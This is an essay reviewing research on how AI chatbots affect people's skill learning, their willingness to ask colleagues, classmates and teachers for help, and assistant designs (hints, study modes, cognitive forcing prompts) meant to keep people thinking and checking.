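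Feedback on one's own attempts seems especially helpful. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to move an average person to about the top sixth of the original group. People had to write their own responses before the AI could evaluate them, so it could not replace the practice.

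*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who got mathematics hints written by ChatGPT made learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. Gains from hints written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's hints. So the source of the help is unlikely to be what hurt the Turkish pupils.

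What people can do afterwards also depends on whether they are still learning a skill or only need to maintain it. A junior developer who hands over her first program in an unfamiliar library misses the practice she would have learned from, while an expert misses one more repetition of something she has done hundreds of times. Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work people already know how to do while slowing their progress with new skills.

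Even the most skilled support agents followed more of the AI's suggestions over time, although the quality of their chats fell slightly. They still had the AI at the time, so this isn't evidence that they lost skill, but skill loss might begin this way.

All these explanations go somewhat beyond the experiments. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes, researchers can randomly assign a chatbot or a kind of feedback, but not what goes on in a person's head. The guided tutor protected the Turkish pupils' exam scores, plausibly by making them think, but the trial did not measure this directly.

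### How much of this comes from removing judgement?

None of these studies isolates the effect of removing judgement. They changed people's access to help, or the kind of help they got, but don't show what would have happened if people had asked a person instead.

Some of the comparisons show that private help need not be harmful. The Turkish pupils could ask either chatbot without involving a teacher or classmate, but only those with the open one did worse on the exam. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study could ask the agent or the limited chatbot equally privately, but they understood their code less after using the agent. What the assistants supplied mattered more than embarrassment, which can't easily explain either difference.

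Wu and colleagues came closest to varying only the price of asking for help. Every request revealed one correct position, at either price. People made an average of 6.7 requests at the lower price and 3.3 at the higher one, though the evidence for this difference is weak. About 40% of people who could buy help never did. If embarrassment works like a price, removing it might also lead people to ask more and then work more slowly on their own.

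But losing points and losing reputation could affect people quite differently. The points lost were the same for everyone and for every request, whereas asking a colleague embarrasses some people far more than others and may be worse when they ask for the whole answer. Wu and colleagues offered only one kind of help, so their experiment can't show whether people switch from hints to answers when asking carries a smaller penalty. The trials suggest that people would learn less if removing judgement caused such a switch, but it remains unproven that it does.

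Another difficulty is that most of these experiments compared AI with working alone, whereas the accounts employee in the earlier example might otherwise have asked the man at the next desk. Of her ten weekly questions to the chatbot, four replaced questions to him, three got her past problems she couldn't have solved, and three replaced work she would have managed herself.

If her colleague used to hand her finished formulas, she loses no practice by taking those four questions to the assistant instead. She does lose practice on the three problems she could have solved herself, and the trials give good reason to worry about those. For the three she could not have solved, the effect depends on whether she would have learned anything from failing. An average over all ten could hide a gain on some problems and a loss on others.

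The essay experiment did include a human expert, and students learned about as much with ChatGPT as with the expert. But the expert and ChatGPT differed in more than how comfortable students felt asking for help. Anthropic lists how AI and human help differ during learning as one of the questions its own trial did not answer.

People who have been too embarrassed to ask for help may also differ from the people in these trials. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people without AI solved 77% of the test problems, so the chatbot mostly replaced work that participants could do themselves. A student who is stuck and too ashamed to raise a hand may lose less useful practice by using a chatbot. The Turkish trial is a reason not to rely on this, however. Pupils with only books and notes scored 28 out of 100 in practice, so most of them were struggling, but they still did better on the exam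 than pupils who could ask the open chatbot for the answer.

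## Do people stop asking colleagues, classmates and teachers?

Many people who use AI say they now ask colleagues and classmates less, though they don't seem to have stopped altogether. In the most direct experiment, workers who imagined using AI for a task were somewhat less inclined to ask a colleague for feedback on it. Nearly all the evidence is about what people say they do or would do, because researchers have rarely counted the questions people ask one another.

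A missed conversation matters for reliance because the man at the next desk might have corrected the accounts employee's question, mentioned that the format changes every quarter or spotted a mistake in the chatbot's formula. In Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier* (2025), the workplace consultant Kelly Monahan says colleagues should challenge each other's ideas and worries about what happens to organisations when they don't.

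### Asking for feedback after using AI

Chow and colleagues asked 248 American knowledge workers, mostly analysts, software developers, project managers and writers, to imagine preparing a presentation due the same day. Each person read about ten versions of the situation, which gave 2,444 usable judgements. In most versions they had just done part of the work with AI, and in one or two they had done it without AI. For each version, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback on the task, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

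The average rating was 0.24 points lower when people imagined having used AI, about what would happen if a quarter of them lowered every rating by one point. They also felt less connected to the colleague, by a similar amount. The size of the drop depended on the task.

| Task | Fall in intention to seek feedback after using AI |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 0.41 |
| Proofing (getting feedback on a piece of work) | 0.26 |
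| Getting reassurance about one's own view | 0.17 (could be chance) |
| Searching for information | 0.12 (could be chance) |

People were least interested in a colleague's help with searching, whether or not they had used AI, so that interest had less room to fall. The fall for brainstorming is harder to dismiss, because it is difficult to tell whether a list of ideas is good enough. A chatbot can produce ten plausible ideas and leave out the one a colleague would have suggested, whereas someone searching for last month's total can tell whether they have found it.

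The proofing result matters most for the checking of AI's answers. If people are less likely to show a colleague work that AI helped produce, they lose a check on work that may contain AI's mistakes. They may still check it themselves, as one participant planned to do.

Whether AI had assisted with the task or done all of it made no significant difference. In the learning experiments, people who took answers usually did worse afterwards than people who took hints, but the kind of help may not affect whether people go on to consult a colleague. Chow and colleagues suggest that how people got help matters little once they feel they have had enough.

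Participants were also no keener to involve a colleague when the AI had only general knowledge than when it could read the company's documents and messages. This is worrying because an assistant with only general knowledge can't know about the quarterly change of format, so a colleague has more to add.

These results show what people said they would do in imagined situations. The researchers chose people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and did not distrust it, so someone who doubts AI might still take its work to a colleague. The first scenario never involved AI, and people may answer the first question more generously than later ones. The researchers adjusted for a steady decline over the ten scenarios, which was too small to explain much of the result, but that adjustment would not correct for higher answers on the first scenario alone.

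The experiment also provides little evidence about embarrassment, because it compared doing the task with and without AI, and AI changes both how much help a person still needs and how it feels to ask. Several participants said they would need their colleague less. Chow and colleagues cite a similar finding from Yu and colleagues' survey of Chinese service employees, in which those who worked more with AI sought less help, apparently because they felt better able to cope.

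Junior staff in the AI scenarios scored about half a point lower than managers on seeking feedback. Chow and colleagues take this as a sign that junior workers' relationships are more vulnerable to AI. But the comparison included only 21 managers and left out the scenarios without AI, so junior staff may have been less inclined to ask even without AI.

### Private and shared conversations with AI

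In half of the AI scenarios, people used the assistant privately, and in the other half they used it in a shared workspace where colleagues could read the conversation. Private use lowered the intention to seek feedback by 0.31 points compared with shared use. Combined with the overall fall, this suggests that the intention was roughly 0.09 points lower with shared use than without AI, and roughly 0.39 points lower with private use.

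Participants gave several reasons for finding it easier to ask after shared use. The colleague could already see the problem, so they wouldn't have to explain it from the beginning. The conversation showed that they had tried to solve it themselves. They also didn't have to reveal that they had used AI, which can also hurt their reputation. One person said that asking after private use felt "more vulnerable and like more of an imposition".

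This seems to conflict with Almog's finding that people relied less on AI when an evaluator could see them doing it. But his evaluator was deciding whom to hire again, whereas the colleagues in these scenarios were peers the participant already got on with. People may be happy for a friendly colleague to see a conversation they would hide from a manager.

The scenarios also placed people in the shared workspace, and participants weren't asked whether they would choose it. The accounts employee might not want the whole office to read her question about lookup formulas, and might open a private chatbot on her phone instead. If she did use the shared workspace, her colleague might have to read forty messages to find out what she wanted. Chow and colleagues warn that this shifts much of the work of asking to the helper.

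### Newcomers who want to look good

New employees have the most to learn about their workplace and often the most to lose by asking a foolish question. Zhao's *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work* describes a University of Amsterdam study that surveyed more than 400 new employees several times, starting when all of them had been with their employer for less than six months.

Newcomers who most wanted to stand out as competent tended to ask colleagues, while those who most wanted to avoid looking incompetent tended to ask AI. The first group saw a question as a chance to show initiative, and the second saw it as a risk. This fits the idea that some people turn to AI because of the social cost of asking colleagues. It also shows that asking a person can bring a social reward, which people lose if they stop asking colleagues.

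Asking AI was associated with getting work done faster, while asking colleagues was associated with closer bonds and a stronger sense of belonging. Zhao's summary gives no effect sizes, and a survey can't rule out that sociable people both ask more questions and settle in more easily.

Some of the questions to AI may also be new ones, since a newcomer who dreads looking incompetent might otherwise have asked nobody.

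### Classmates who pass on the chatbot's answer

Students who keep asking classmates for help can still end up getting it from AI. Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities between June and October 2024 for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*. Thirteen described how help between students now involved AI. Some had asked a friend for help and been referred to ChatGPT. One student who never used AI herself asked friends for a hint and got code they had generated with it. Another admitted that she put friends' questions into ChatGPT and passed on the replies, and said her friends thanked her warmly.

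People who check a chatbot's answer with a classmate or colleague may think they have a second opinion when the other person is repeating the chatbot without saying so. Suppose a chatbot and a classmate are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1 question in 100. If the classmate only repeats what the chatbot told him, both will be wrong on 10 in 100, and their agreement will make the wrong answers seem more reliable.

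Students also get more than an answer from asking a friend. One student missed the camaraderie of being stuck on an assignment together, but said that nobody was going to ask if ChatGPT had solved the problem. Another compared code to handwriting, saying that AI produces a single standard style while friends show you several ways to write the same thing. Seeing a different method can help a student notice when the usual one doesn't apply.

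Hou and colleagues conclude that AI may be eroding learning communities. Their interviews show that some students who ask friends for help are told to use a chatbot instead, but not how often this happens or whether students help each other less overall. The interviews also relied on memory. One student said the biggest change she had seen was being told to "just ChatGPT that", but she was in her first year and had never known university without ChatGPT. Another thought his classmates had become less sociable but that he had changed "only a little bit". If most students would say the same, the change is smaller than their descriptions of one another suggest.

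In an earlier survey by the same research group, *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences*, 31 of 47 students asked friends for help at least once a week, 21 asked instructors and 20 asked ChatGPT. Sixteen never used ChatGPT. The students answered between July and October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, so the survey is useful as a record of early use but a poor guide to 2026. It also can't show whether the students who used ChatGPT had previously asked friends more often.

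### What workers report

Large surveys suggest that many workers have shifted some of their questions from colleagues to AI, but companies with something to sell paid for most of these surveys. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* describes a survey of more than 22,000 employees, conducted in June and July 2026 by MyIQ, which sells intelligence tests and cognitive training. In it, 74% of regular AI users said they now took questions to a chatbot that they would once have asked a colleague, and 59% of workers said they asked for second opinions less often.

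The first figure counts everyone who has redirected at least some questions, so someone who now asks a chatbot instead of a colleague for synonyms counts the same as someone who no longer speaks to the team. The second figure comes closer to measuring how much checking has been lost, but it relies on people's memory of how often they used to ask. MyIQ cautions that its results do not establish that AI weakens relationships at work.

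Whether people ask a person also depends on the kind of question. Adobe, which sells AI software, surveyed over 1,000 full-time employees who used AI every week (Mousicos, 2026, *Workers Are Asking AI Agents Questions Over Their Managers*). For an obvious question, 68% said they would ask an AI agent and 4% their manager. Obvious questions are the most embarrassing to ask a manager, but they are also the ones AI is most likely to get right, so people lose the least by not asking a person.

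Workers who choose AI over a colleague cite convenience more often than avoiding judgement. Microsoft, another seller of AI, surveyed 31,000 workers in 31 countries for its 2025 Work Trend Index. According to Newser, 42% gave AI's constant availability as a reason and 30% its speed and quality, while 17% liked that it doesn't pass judgement and 16% that it doesn't get impatient. People could choose more than one reason, and some may not admit to embarrassment even in a survey. But if these answers are roughly right, most of the shift away from colleagues would have happened even if nobody minded asking them.

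If people don't consult their colleagues before sending them work, the colleagues may find the problems afterwards. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports a survey of 1,150 American desk workers that the coaching company ran with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In the survey, 40% said they had received AI-generated work in the past month that looked good but lacked substance, and each case took them about two hours to sort out. The survey didn't cover whether the senders had consulted a colleague first, so it can't show that doing so would have saved that time.

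### When colleagues expect you to have asked AI first

Asking a person for help may become more embarrassing when anyone can ask an AI instead. Before chatbots, an accounts employee who asked a colleague about lookup formulas revealed only that she didn't know how to write one. Now she might also look as if she couldn't be bothered to ask a chatbot.

Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit ‘I don’t know’* (2026) describes a Use.ai survey of 10,417 working adults in several regions. Of these, 49% said that managers and colleagues expected or assumed they had asked AI first, and 56% said AI made it feel riskier to admit not knowing something. That risk was reported by 71% of workers under 30 and 44% of those aged 45 and over. Part of this gap may predate AI, because young workers have always had more to prove, although the question was specifically about AI's effect.

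Engineers with a question about a piece of code used to ask the person who wrote it. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* now advises them to ask Claude first. This is sensible advice for most questions, and it could spare people embarrassment by giving them an accepted first step. But an engineer who still feels uneasy after a confident answer from Claude now has to admit to a colleague that the accepted first step wasn't enough.

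If this effect is real, letting people ask a machine without social cost adds some social cost to asking a person. The newcomers who most need local knowledge would face the highest social cost. This worry is plausible and some survey answers support it, but none of these sources measured whether people who face such expectations ask colleagues fewer questions.

### Fewer interruptions and better questions

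In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many now asked Claude first when they had questions they would once have asked colleagues, though about half said they worked with their teams much as before. One employee was glad not to feel bad about taking up a colleague's time, while another disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" from people they enjoyed working with. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often but thought they got better answers and learned faster.

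One employee reported asking far more questions than before, with 80–90% of them going to Claude. This doesn't necessarily mean asking people fewer questions. Someone who used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks 50 in total, 80% of them to Claude, still asks colleagues ten, and those ten may be better questions. Another employee said Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80%, but that the last 20% was crucial and they still talked to people about it.

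These employees build the product they were describing, and their answers weren't anonymous. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people to respond, who may have had stronger opinions than the rest. They are also skilled engineers, so they are unusually good at noticing when a task is beyond Claude's abilities.

That skill is central to the argument for letting AI handle routine questions. The accounts employee's ten weekly questions, worth 1 to 10 points each, illustrate why. Suppose the chatbot supplies 80% of the value of every answer and the man at the next desk could add the other 20%. On her most valuable question he would add 2 points, but the total burden of asking him is still 6 points, so she never asks him. By these numbers she is right not to, and he is interrupted less.

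If she lost only 1 point of time by asking him, she would ask the five most valuable questions and gain 3 points overall. So the embarrassment still matters, but not very much.

Suppose one of her questions depends on the quarterly change of format. The chatbot's answer is worthless, and her colleague's would be worth all 10 points. She would give up 6 points to get his answer if she knew this. But the formula runs without an error message, so she assumes that he could add only 2 points, as usual, and doesn't ask. She has misjudged which question needs a person, and however willing he is to help, he can't correct that unless he happens to see her screen.

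Harjinder Gill, a psychologist at the University of Guelph, similarly told Canadian HR Reporter that experienced workers can often see what AI has missed, but someone who has never written a particular kind of report may not. Gill's students sometimes take a project far in the wrong direction because they assumed something instead of asking. Novices would therefore benefit most from a colleague's local knowledge, but they also have the most trouble recognising when they need it.

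People also learn from colleagues without asking. Anthropic's Claude Code team found that working mostly with AI agents could become lonely, and it started lunches where engineers program in pairs. Fung described the change to Fortune (2026) and said she learned something every time she watched someone work. The accounts employee can't ask about the format change if she has never heard of it, but she might see her colleague deal with it while she waits for him to finish something else.

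People who ask their colleagues fewer questions may still have as much contact with them, though. Chow and colleagues describe research in which people who often used AI at work were lonelier, but also felt a greater need for company, which led them to help their colleagues more. If people spend some of the time AI saves them talking with colleagues, someone might mention the quarterly change before anyone thinks to ask.

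### Practising on AI before asking in class

Using AI first may also prepare people to ask a person. *The Impact of Generative AI on Middle and High School Students’ Willingness* (Cai, 2025) surveyed 37 pupils who used AI every day. About 20 said they felt more confident asking questions in class after using it, and about 23 said it helped them prepare better questions. But 13 said they no longer needed to ask their teachers.

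This encouraging result suggests that a chatbot can help pupils work out what to ask a teacher. But Cai had no comparison group and did not count how often pupils spoke in class. A pupil can feel more confident and still not speak, especially if the chatbot has already given an answer that seems good enough.

The accounts employee could prepare in the same way. She could have the chatbot explain lookup formulas, then ask the man at the next desk only whether anything is odd about the payment lists. That question takes little of his time and doesn't reveal that she can't write a formula. It also gives him a reason to mention that the format changes every quarter.

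## Which designs keep questions easy to ask and still prompt effort and checking?

The most promising designs get people to do some of the thinking themselves while keeping their questions private. In four of six experiments on ways of learning with AI, steering people away from finished answers improved their later test scores. Designs that aim to improve checking have had more mixed results. People can usually switch off either kind of design or open another chatbot.

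The aim is to add effort where it teaches something or catches an error, without making people feel foolish for asking. Suppose the accounts employee pastes in a formula that can't find half of the invoices and asks the chatbot to fix it. The chatbot could reply in one of three ways:

- A full answer: "Here is the corrected formula. Paste it into cell D2."
- A scolding refusal: "You shouldn't rely on AI for this. Learn how formulas work first."
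- A request for her own attempt: "What do you think the formula is comparing?" After she replies, it gives a hint: "Check how each list stores the invoice numbers. Are they text or numbers?"

With the full answer, she finishes quickly but may have to ask again next month. With the refusal, she faces the judgement she was trying to avoid and learns nothing about formulas. The third reply might take her three minutes longer than the first, but she gets some practice, and nobody in the office sees her wrong guess.

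### Trying first and getting hints

An attempt gives the user practice and shows the assistant what she has misunderstood. In a British classroom trial of Google's tutoring model LearnLM, described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the model received each pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the misconception behind it, and instructions to help pupils find their own mistakes. An attempt may also make the final answer easier to check. The accounts employee, for example, will already have some idea of the total.

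The evidence for having people try a problem before asking for help is encouraging but limited. People in Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment improved more if they worked alone for longer before asking, but they chose how long to wait, so the waiting may not have caused the improvement. In research by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, novice programmers had to explain their reasoning step by step before they received code from an AI. The requirement kept them engaged and discouraged passive copying (cited in Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*).

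But a complete beginner may have nothing to try, and someone in a hurry can type anything to get past the question. The chatbot could accept "I have no idea" as an attempt and reply with a simple explanation, which would suit the beginners Nelson-Le Gall described.

Hints have been tested more thoroughly. Contractor and Reyes review six experiments in which researchers randomly assigned learners to different ways of using the same AI tool. The table gives the effect on later test scores in standard deviations.

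| How researchers steered learners | Effect on later scores |
|---|---|
| A tutor that withheld answers | +0.18 |
| A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| Written guidance on using AI | +0.22 |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| A tutor that gave step-by-step support | No clear difference from ChatGPT |
| Written guidance, in another experiment | No clear gain in exam scores |

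The tutor in the first row is Bastani and colleagues' guided tutor. It avoided the open chatbot's harm to exam scores, but students who used it scored no better than those who used books and notes. A design can therefore be better than an ordinary chatbot and still be no better than working without AI. The 0.78 effect is so much larger than the others that it would be unwise to expect it elsewhere.

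In a university statistics course, students who received guidance on using a chatbot asked more about reasoning and used stepwise hints more, according to *Beyond Access* (2026). But the course was small, the researchers did not assign students at random, and the guided group also got extra training and reminders. The extra attention alone may have made those students more careful.

Hints should probably end in an answer, because people who never get one from a chatbot can get stuck or switch to another. Some people will rush through the hints to the answer, as many geometry pupils did, but half of Kapoor and colleagues' students never pressed the button that showed the solution. The chatbot could also ask the person to do some work after it gives the answer. Geometry pupils who had to name the theorem behind each step, and were told whether they were right, understood more than those who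 only solved the problems. The chatbot could give the accounts employee her formula after two hints, then require her to predict what would make it fail.

### Stopping to think before accepting an answer

Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, make people stop and reason when they might otherwise accept a wrong answer. An assistant might delay its recommendation or make the user decide before seeing it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

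If the accounts employee estimates the total before she sees the chatbot's figure and the two differ widely, she knows that something is wrong. If they agree, she learns less, since both figures could fail to account for the quarterly change of format. The comparison also helps only if her estimate is good enough, and an experienced worker is more likely to produce a good estimate than someone in her second week.

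In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that Ghosh and colleagues describe, asking people to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than explaining the suggestion did. But people tended to find the most effective interruptions frustrating or cumbersome, a serious problem for a design that depends on people continuing to use it.

Ghosh and colleagues tested gentler prompts with 214 people who reviewed an AI's writing. In each of five tasks, such as analysing product reviews, people saw the AI's plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. One group answered short quizzes about the plan's assumptions. Another chose the plan's most important step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both exercises and a fourth did neither. Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work,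 and the researchers recorded whether people had noticed the errors.

People who considered assumptions missed fewer errors than people who answered the "what if" questions, but neither group differed clearly from the group with no prompt. Doing both exercises didn't clearly help either. The recommendation to ask about assumptions therefore rests mostly on the comparison with the "what if" questions, which may have distracted people.

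A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. It found that people prompted to consider assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people with no prompt. But it also found that drafts with errors were easier to judge than drafts without them, which is the opposite of the raw results. The researchers may have reversed a label, which would mean the prompt made feedback more accurate, not less.

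The prompts did not noticeably increase people's reported workload, so interruptions don't have to be exhausting. In separate interviews with 12 people, the prompts often led participants to look again at the source document, which they might otherwise have ignored.

A question about assumptions would suit the payment lists well. The chatbot could point out that its formula assumes the lists keep the same columns all year. If the accounts employee doesn't know whether they do, she could ask the man at the next desk a short, sensible question without revealing that she can't write the formula.

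### Showing sources, doubt and influence

An assistant can also make checking easier by showing where its answer came from. Welzel and Vincent cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect answers more. Clickable sources instead led people to rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones.

Sources help only if they are real and people open them. Chatbots sometimes invent references, and the students Ouyang and Narechania observed seldom clicked on the references they got. For a formula, a test would be more useful than a source. The chatbot could run the formula on last month's lists and show the result next to the total the office already has, so the accounts employee can compare them in seconds.

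Statements of doubt could help her choose which answers to check, as a colleague's hesitation did, but only if the chatbot is wrong more often when it expresses doubt. If it added "I'm not sure" to every answer, the warning wouldn't help her choose, and she would soon stop reading it.

People may also fail to notice how much an AI has influenced their writing. In Welzel and Vincent's experiment, full AI answers clearly influenced people's wording and structure, while bullet points mainly affected their tone. Bullet points may leave writers more room for their own words. But people received full answers for an analytical task and bullet points for a creative one, so the tasks could explain some of the difference.

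Welzel and Vincent built a reflective writing interface, an editor that shows writers how closely their draft resembles the AI text they have consulted. Writers paste that text into a side panel, and bars rise or fall with the resemblance as they type. The editor doesn't block copying or involve a teacher or manager, so in principle it can encourage reflection without adding judgement by other people.

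Four university students tried the editor while thinking aloud. One saw a bar jump after pasting in AI text, and another tried to make the bars go down. A third thought the display meant there was room to rely more on the AI. The bars helped these students notice their AI use, but the students didn't all respond in the same way.

A test with four students is too small to show whether the interface improves writing, and text with a low score can still be wrong. If the chatbot drafts a wrong explanation for a late payment, the accounts employee could lower the bars by rewording every sentence while keeping the mistake. A student might do the same to avoid an accusation of cheating. The display measures only how closely the text resembles the chatbot's, so it would need to be combined with some check of whether the text is right.

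### Teaching pupils what to ask for

Teachers can teach people to use the chatbot better instead of changing it. Valle Torre and colleagues tried this with 18 pupils in an elective programming course at a Dutch high school. For six weeks, the pupils used a chatbot beside their code without guidance on what to ask. They then took a midterm exam without the chatbot.

Pupils who made a larger share of executive requests, which ask for solutions, did much worse in the exam (correlation −0.85). Instrumental requests, which ask for understanding, had almost no link with grades (−0.05). Nearly a fifth of all messages were questions pupils had copied from the assignment.

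Asking for solutions may have kept pupils from learning, but pupils who were already struggling probably also asked for more solutions. There was some sign of this in that pupils who sent more requests overall had lower grades, but the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for programming experience. They did not report the same adjustment for the share of executive requests.

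The researchers then led a class discussion about the two kinds of request. Each pupil also reviewed their own requests in brief one-to-one sessions with a researcher. The course continued for another six weeks and ended with a final exam, which pupils again took without the chatbot.

The share of executive requests fell significantly among the 14 pupils with usable data from both halves. Before the lessons, they often hit an error, asked for a fix and pasted in the code they received. Afterwards, they more often consulted the chatbot when their code was already working, perhaps to plan the next step.

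Valle Torre and colleagues also followed 19 pupils at another school who used the same chatbot without lessons on asking for help. These pupils gradually used it less, and their share of executive requests fluctuated but trended slightly downward. The researchers conclude that the lessons caused the improvement at the first school. That is plausible, but the comparison pupils had a different teacher and took no midterm, and their share of executive requests may have been falling even without the lessons.

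The one-to-one sessions might also have worked by reminding pupils that someone reads their messages. A pupil who has just discussed those messages with a researcher may feel embarrassed to paste in another assignment question. The total number of requests fell as well, although fading novelty probably explains some of that drop. Such lessons might work better if pupils reviewed their own messages in private.

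Average grades rose from 7.28 at the midterm to 7.56 in the final exam, which could be due to chance or an easier exam. Pupils who changed how they asked for help did not always get better grades. One pupil, called Mary in the study, began asking for general methods instead of fixes, and her grade rose from 7.30 to 8.65. Another, called Sam, went from 58% executive requests to 64% instrumental ones, but Sam's grade fell from 5.50 to 4.37. Valle Torre and colleagues suspect that some pupils knew too little of the basics for better questions to be enough.

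Similarly, geometry pupils used hints more carefully with the Help Tutor but learned no more geometry. In one experiment that Contractor and Reyes review, written guidance made students paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. A school that tries such lessons should therefore measure what pupils can do without AI as well as what they type into it.

Training in how to think may be a useful addition. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that the company ran with researchers at Bocconi University on more than 1,000 students. Students who could use ChatGPT handed in better and more coherent work, and practice in causal reasoning had a separate, complementary benefit. The experiment measured the quality of an assignment, so it doesn't show that either ChatGPT or the practice improved what students could do alone.

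### Reducing help as skill grows

A beginner may need a worked solution for a task that she could do with a single hint a month later. An assistant could give less help as she improves. It might explain the whole formula for her first payment report, leave one part blank for her to fill in on the second, and only check her version by the fourth.

Reducing help as people improve is an old idea in teaching, but Contractor and Reyes don't describe it in any of the six experiments on steering learners. It is also hard to do well with a chatbot. The geometry tutor could estimate a pupil's skill because it recorded each step. A chatbot may receive only a correct formula that someone else wrote, take it as evidence that the accounts employee has learned the method, and withdraw help too early.

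The assistant also has to keep a record of her weaknesses to follow her progress. The record is harmless if only she can see it, but if her manager can read it, every basic question becomes evidence that she is still a beginner, and she has a good reason to ask on her phone instead.

Valle Torre and colleagues suggest a simpler adjustment. After several requests for fixes in a row, the chatbot would say that the pupil seems stuck and ask what the code was supposed to do. This could help a pupil who is copying without thinking, but it could also feel like the uninvited help that threatened people's sense of competence in Harari and Amir's experiments. Pupils might mind the prompt less if they could turn it off or ask for it in advance.

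Another design leaves regular gaps in the help. Customer-support agents had such gaps by accident, because their AI offered no suggestions in many chats, and they kept some of their improvement when the system failed. The accounts employee could write every third formula herself and then compare it with the chatbot's. This wouldn't require estimating her skill or recording her mistakes.

### Study modes from the AI companies

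OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer settings that guide people towards an answer instead of supplying it immediately. OpenAI released ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025. Its head of education, Leah Belsky, argued that "Learning requires friction" (Langreo, 2025, *What Teachers Should Know About ChatGPT’s New Study Mode Feature*). The mode takes users through a problem in steps and checks whether they have understood.

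Google's Guided Learning followed a week later. Heymans (2025), in *Guided Learning in Gemini*, says it uses open-ended questions, step-by-step explanations and quizzes in a "judgment-free space". Users had told Google that they valued a safe place to ask any question, so the company was explicitly trying to keep questions easy to ask while making users do more of the work.

Anthropic's learning mode also uses questions to help people reach their own answers. The company's *Navigating AI in education together* promises that the mode will focus on principles instead of solutions. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reports that the company first limited the mode to education accounts and later opened it to everyone. A version for programmers explains the decisions Claude makes as it writes code, which is closer to a worked example than to a series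 of hints.

These modes don't always work as intended. At launch, study mode was ordinary ChatGPT with special instructions, and OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* acknowledged that this caused some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. In dozens of informal test conversations reported in *TeachLM* (2025), the three companies' modes sometimes gave away answers or failed to deal with a student's confusion. All three companies have since released better models, so those faults may now be less common. The Dutch pupils' chatbot also had instructions to avoid direct solutions, but before the lessons pupils often managed to get code they could paste.

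OpenAI tested study mode in a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics (*New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes*, 2026). One group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries. The others could use one of two versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes. Students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience, where technical problems reduced some students' study time.

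Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a larger and longer trial, with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes used Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for about eight weeks, and the rest had standard lessons. Pupils in the Guided Learning classes gained an extra 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The margin of error ranged from almost no extra gain to nearly twice the estimate.

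Teachers set the goals for the lessons, wrote starting questions, put pupils in pairs at a shared device and led a discussion afterwards. Teachers of the comparison classes received the same training, so the training alone can't explain the gain. But the trial tested the whole package, including the new devices and the work in pairs, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the chatbot's way of answering.

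Pupils also worked in pairs, so a classmate could see every question. Only 5% of conversations focused on getting direct answers, perhaps because Guided Learning discouraged it, or because a partner and a teacher were present. Pupils might use the same chatbot differently when alone. The trial therefore gives good reason to try Guided Learning in class, but little evidence of how well it works when questions are private.

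Pupils who started with stronger mathematics skills gained more, with each extra standard deviation of earlier skill adding about 0.2 standard deviations to the benefit. Google and Fab AI suspect that low motivation and weak reading skills held some pupils back. A chatbot that replies to confusion with more written questions could be especially hard for pupils who struggle to read.

Neither company's trial compared its study mode with an ordinary chatbot. The trials show that students can learn well with a mode that guides them, but an ordinary chatbot might have helped as much, as it did in Contractor and Reyes's essay experiment. To find out what the guidance adds, researchers would have to give two groups the same AI and turn the guidance on for only one.

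### When people avoid the extra effort

A student who wants only the answer can switch the guidance off by deleting a small marker from the message box, as OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* explains. BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* objected to the mode for this reason when it appeared. Google and Anthropic also let users decide whether to turn on their modes.

Since July 2026, parents have been able to make study mode the default for new chats on a teenager's linked account, according to OpenAI. But many of the educational features in ChatGPT for Teens work only if parents link accounts and find the right settings, as Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* points out. Even with those settings on, the teenager can open a different chatbot.

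A stricter assistant can therefore teach less overall if it drives people away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student learns 10 points per question from a strict tutor, 8 from a milder tutor that eventually gives the answer, and 2 from an ordinary chatbot. If the strict tutor annoys her so much that she asks the chatbot half of her questions instead, she learns an average of 6 points per question. If she uses the milder tutor and asks the chatbot only a tenth of her questions, she averages 7.4.

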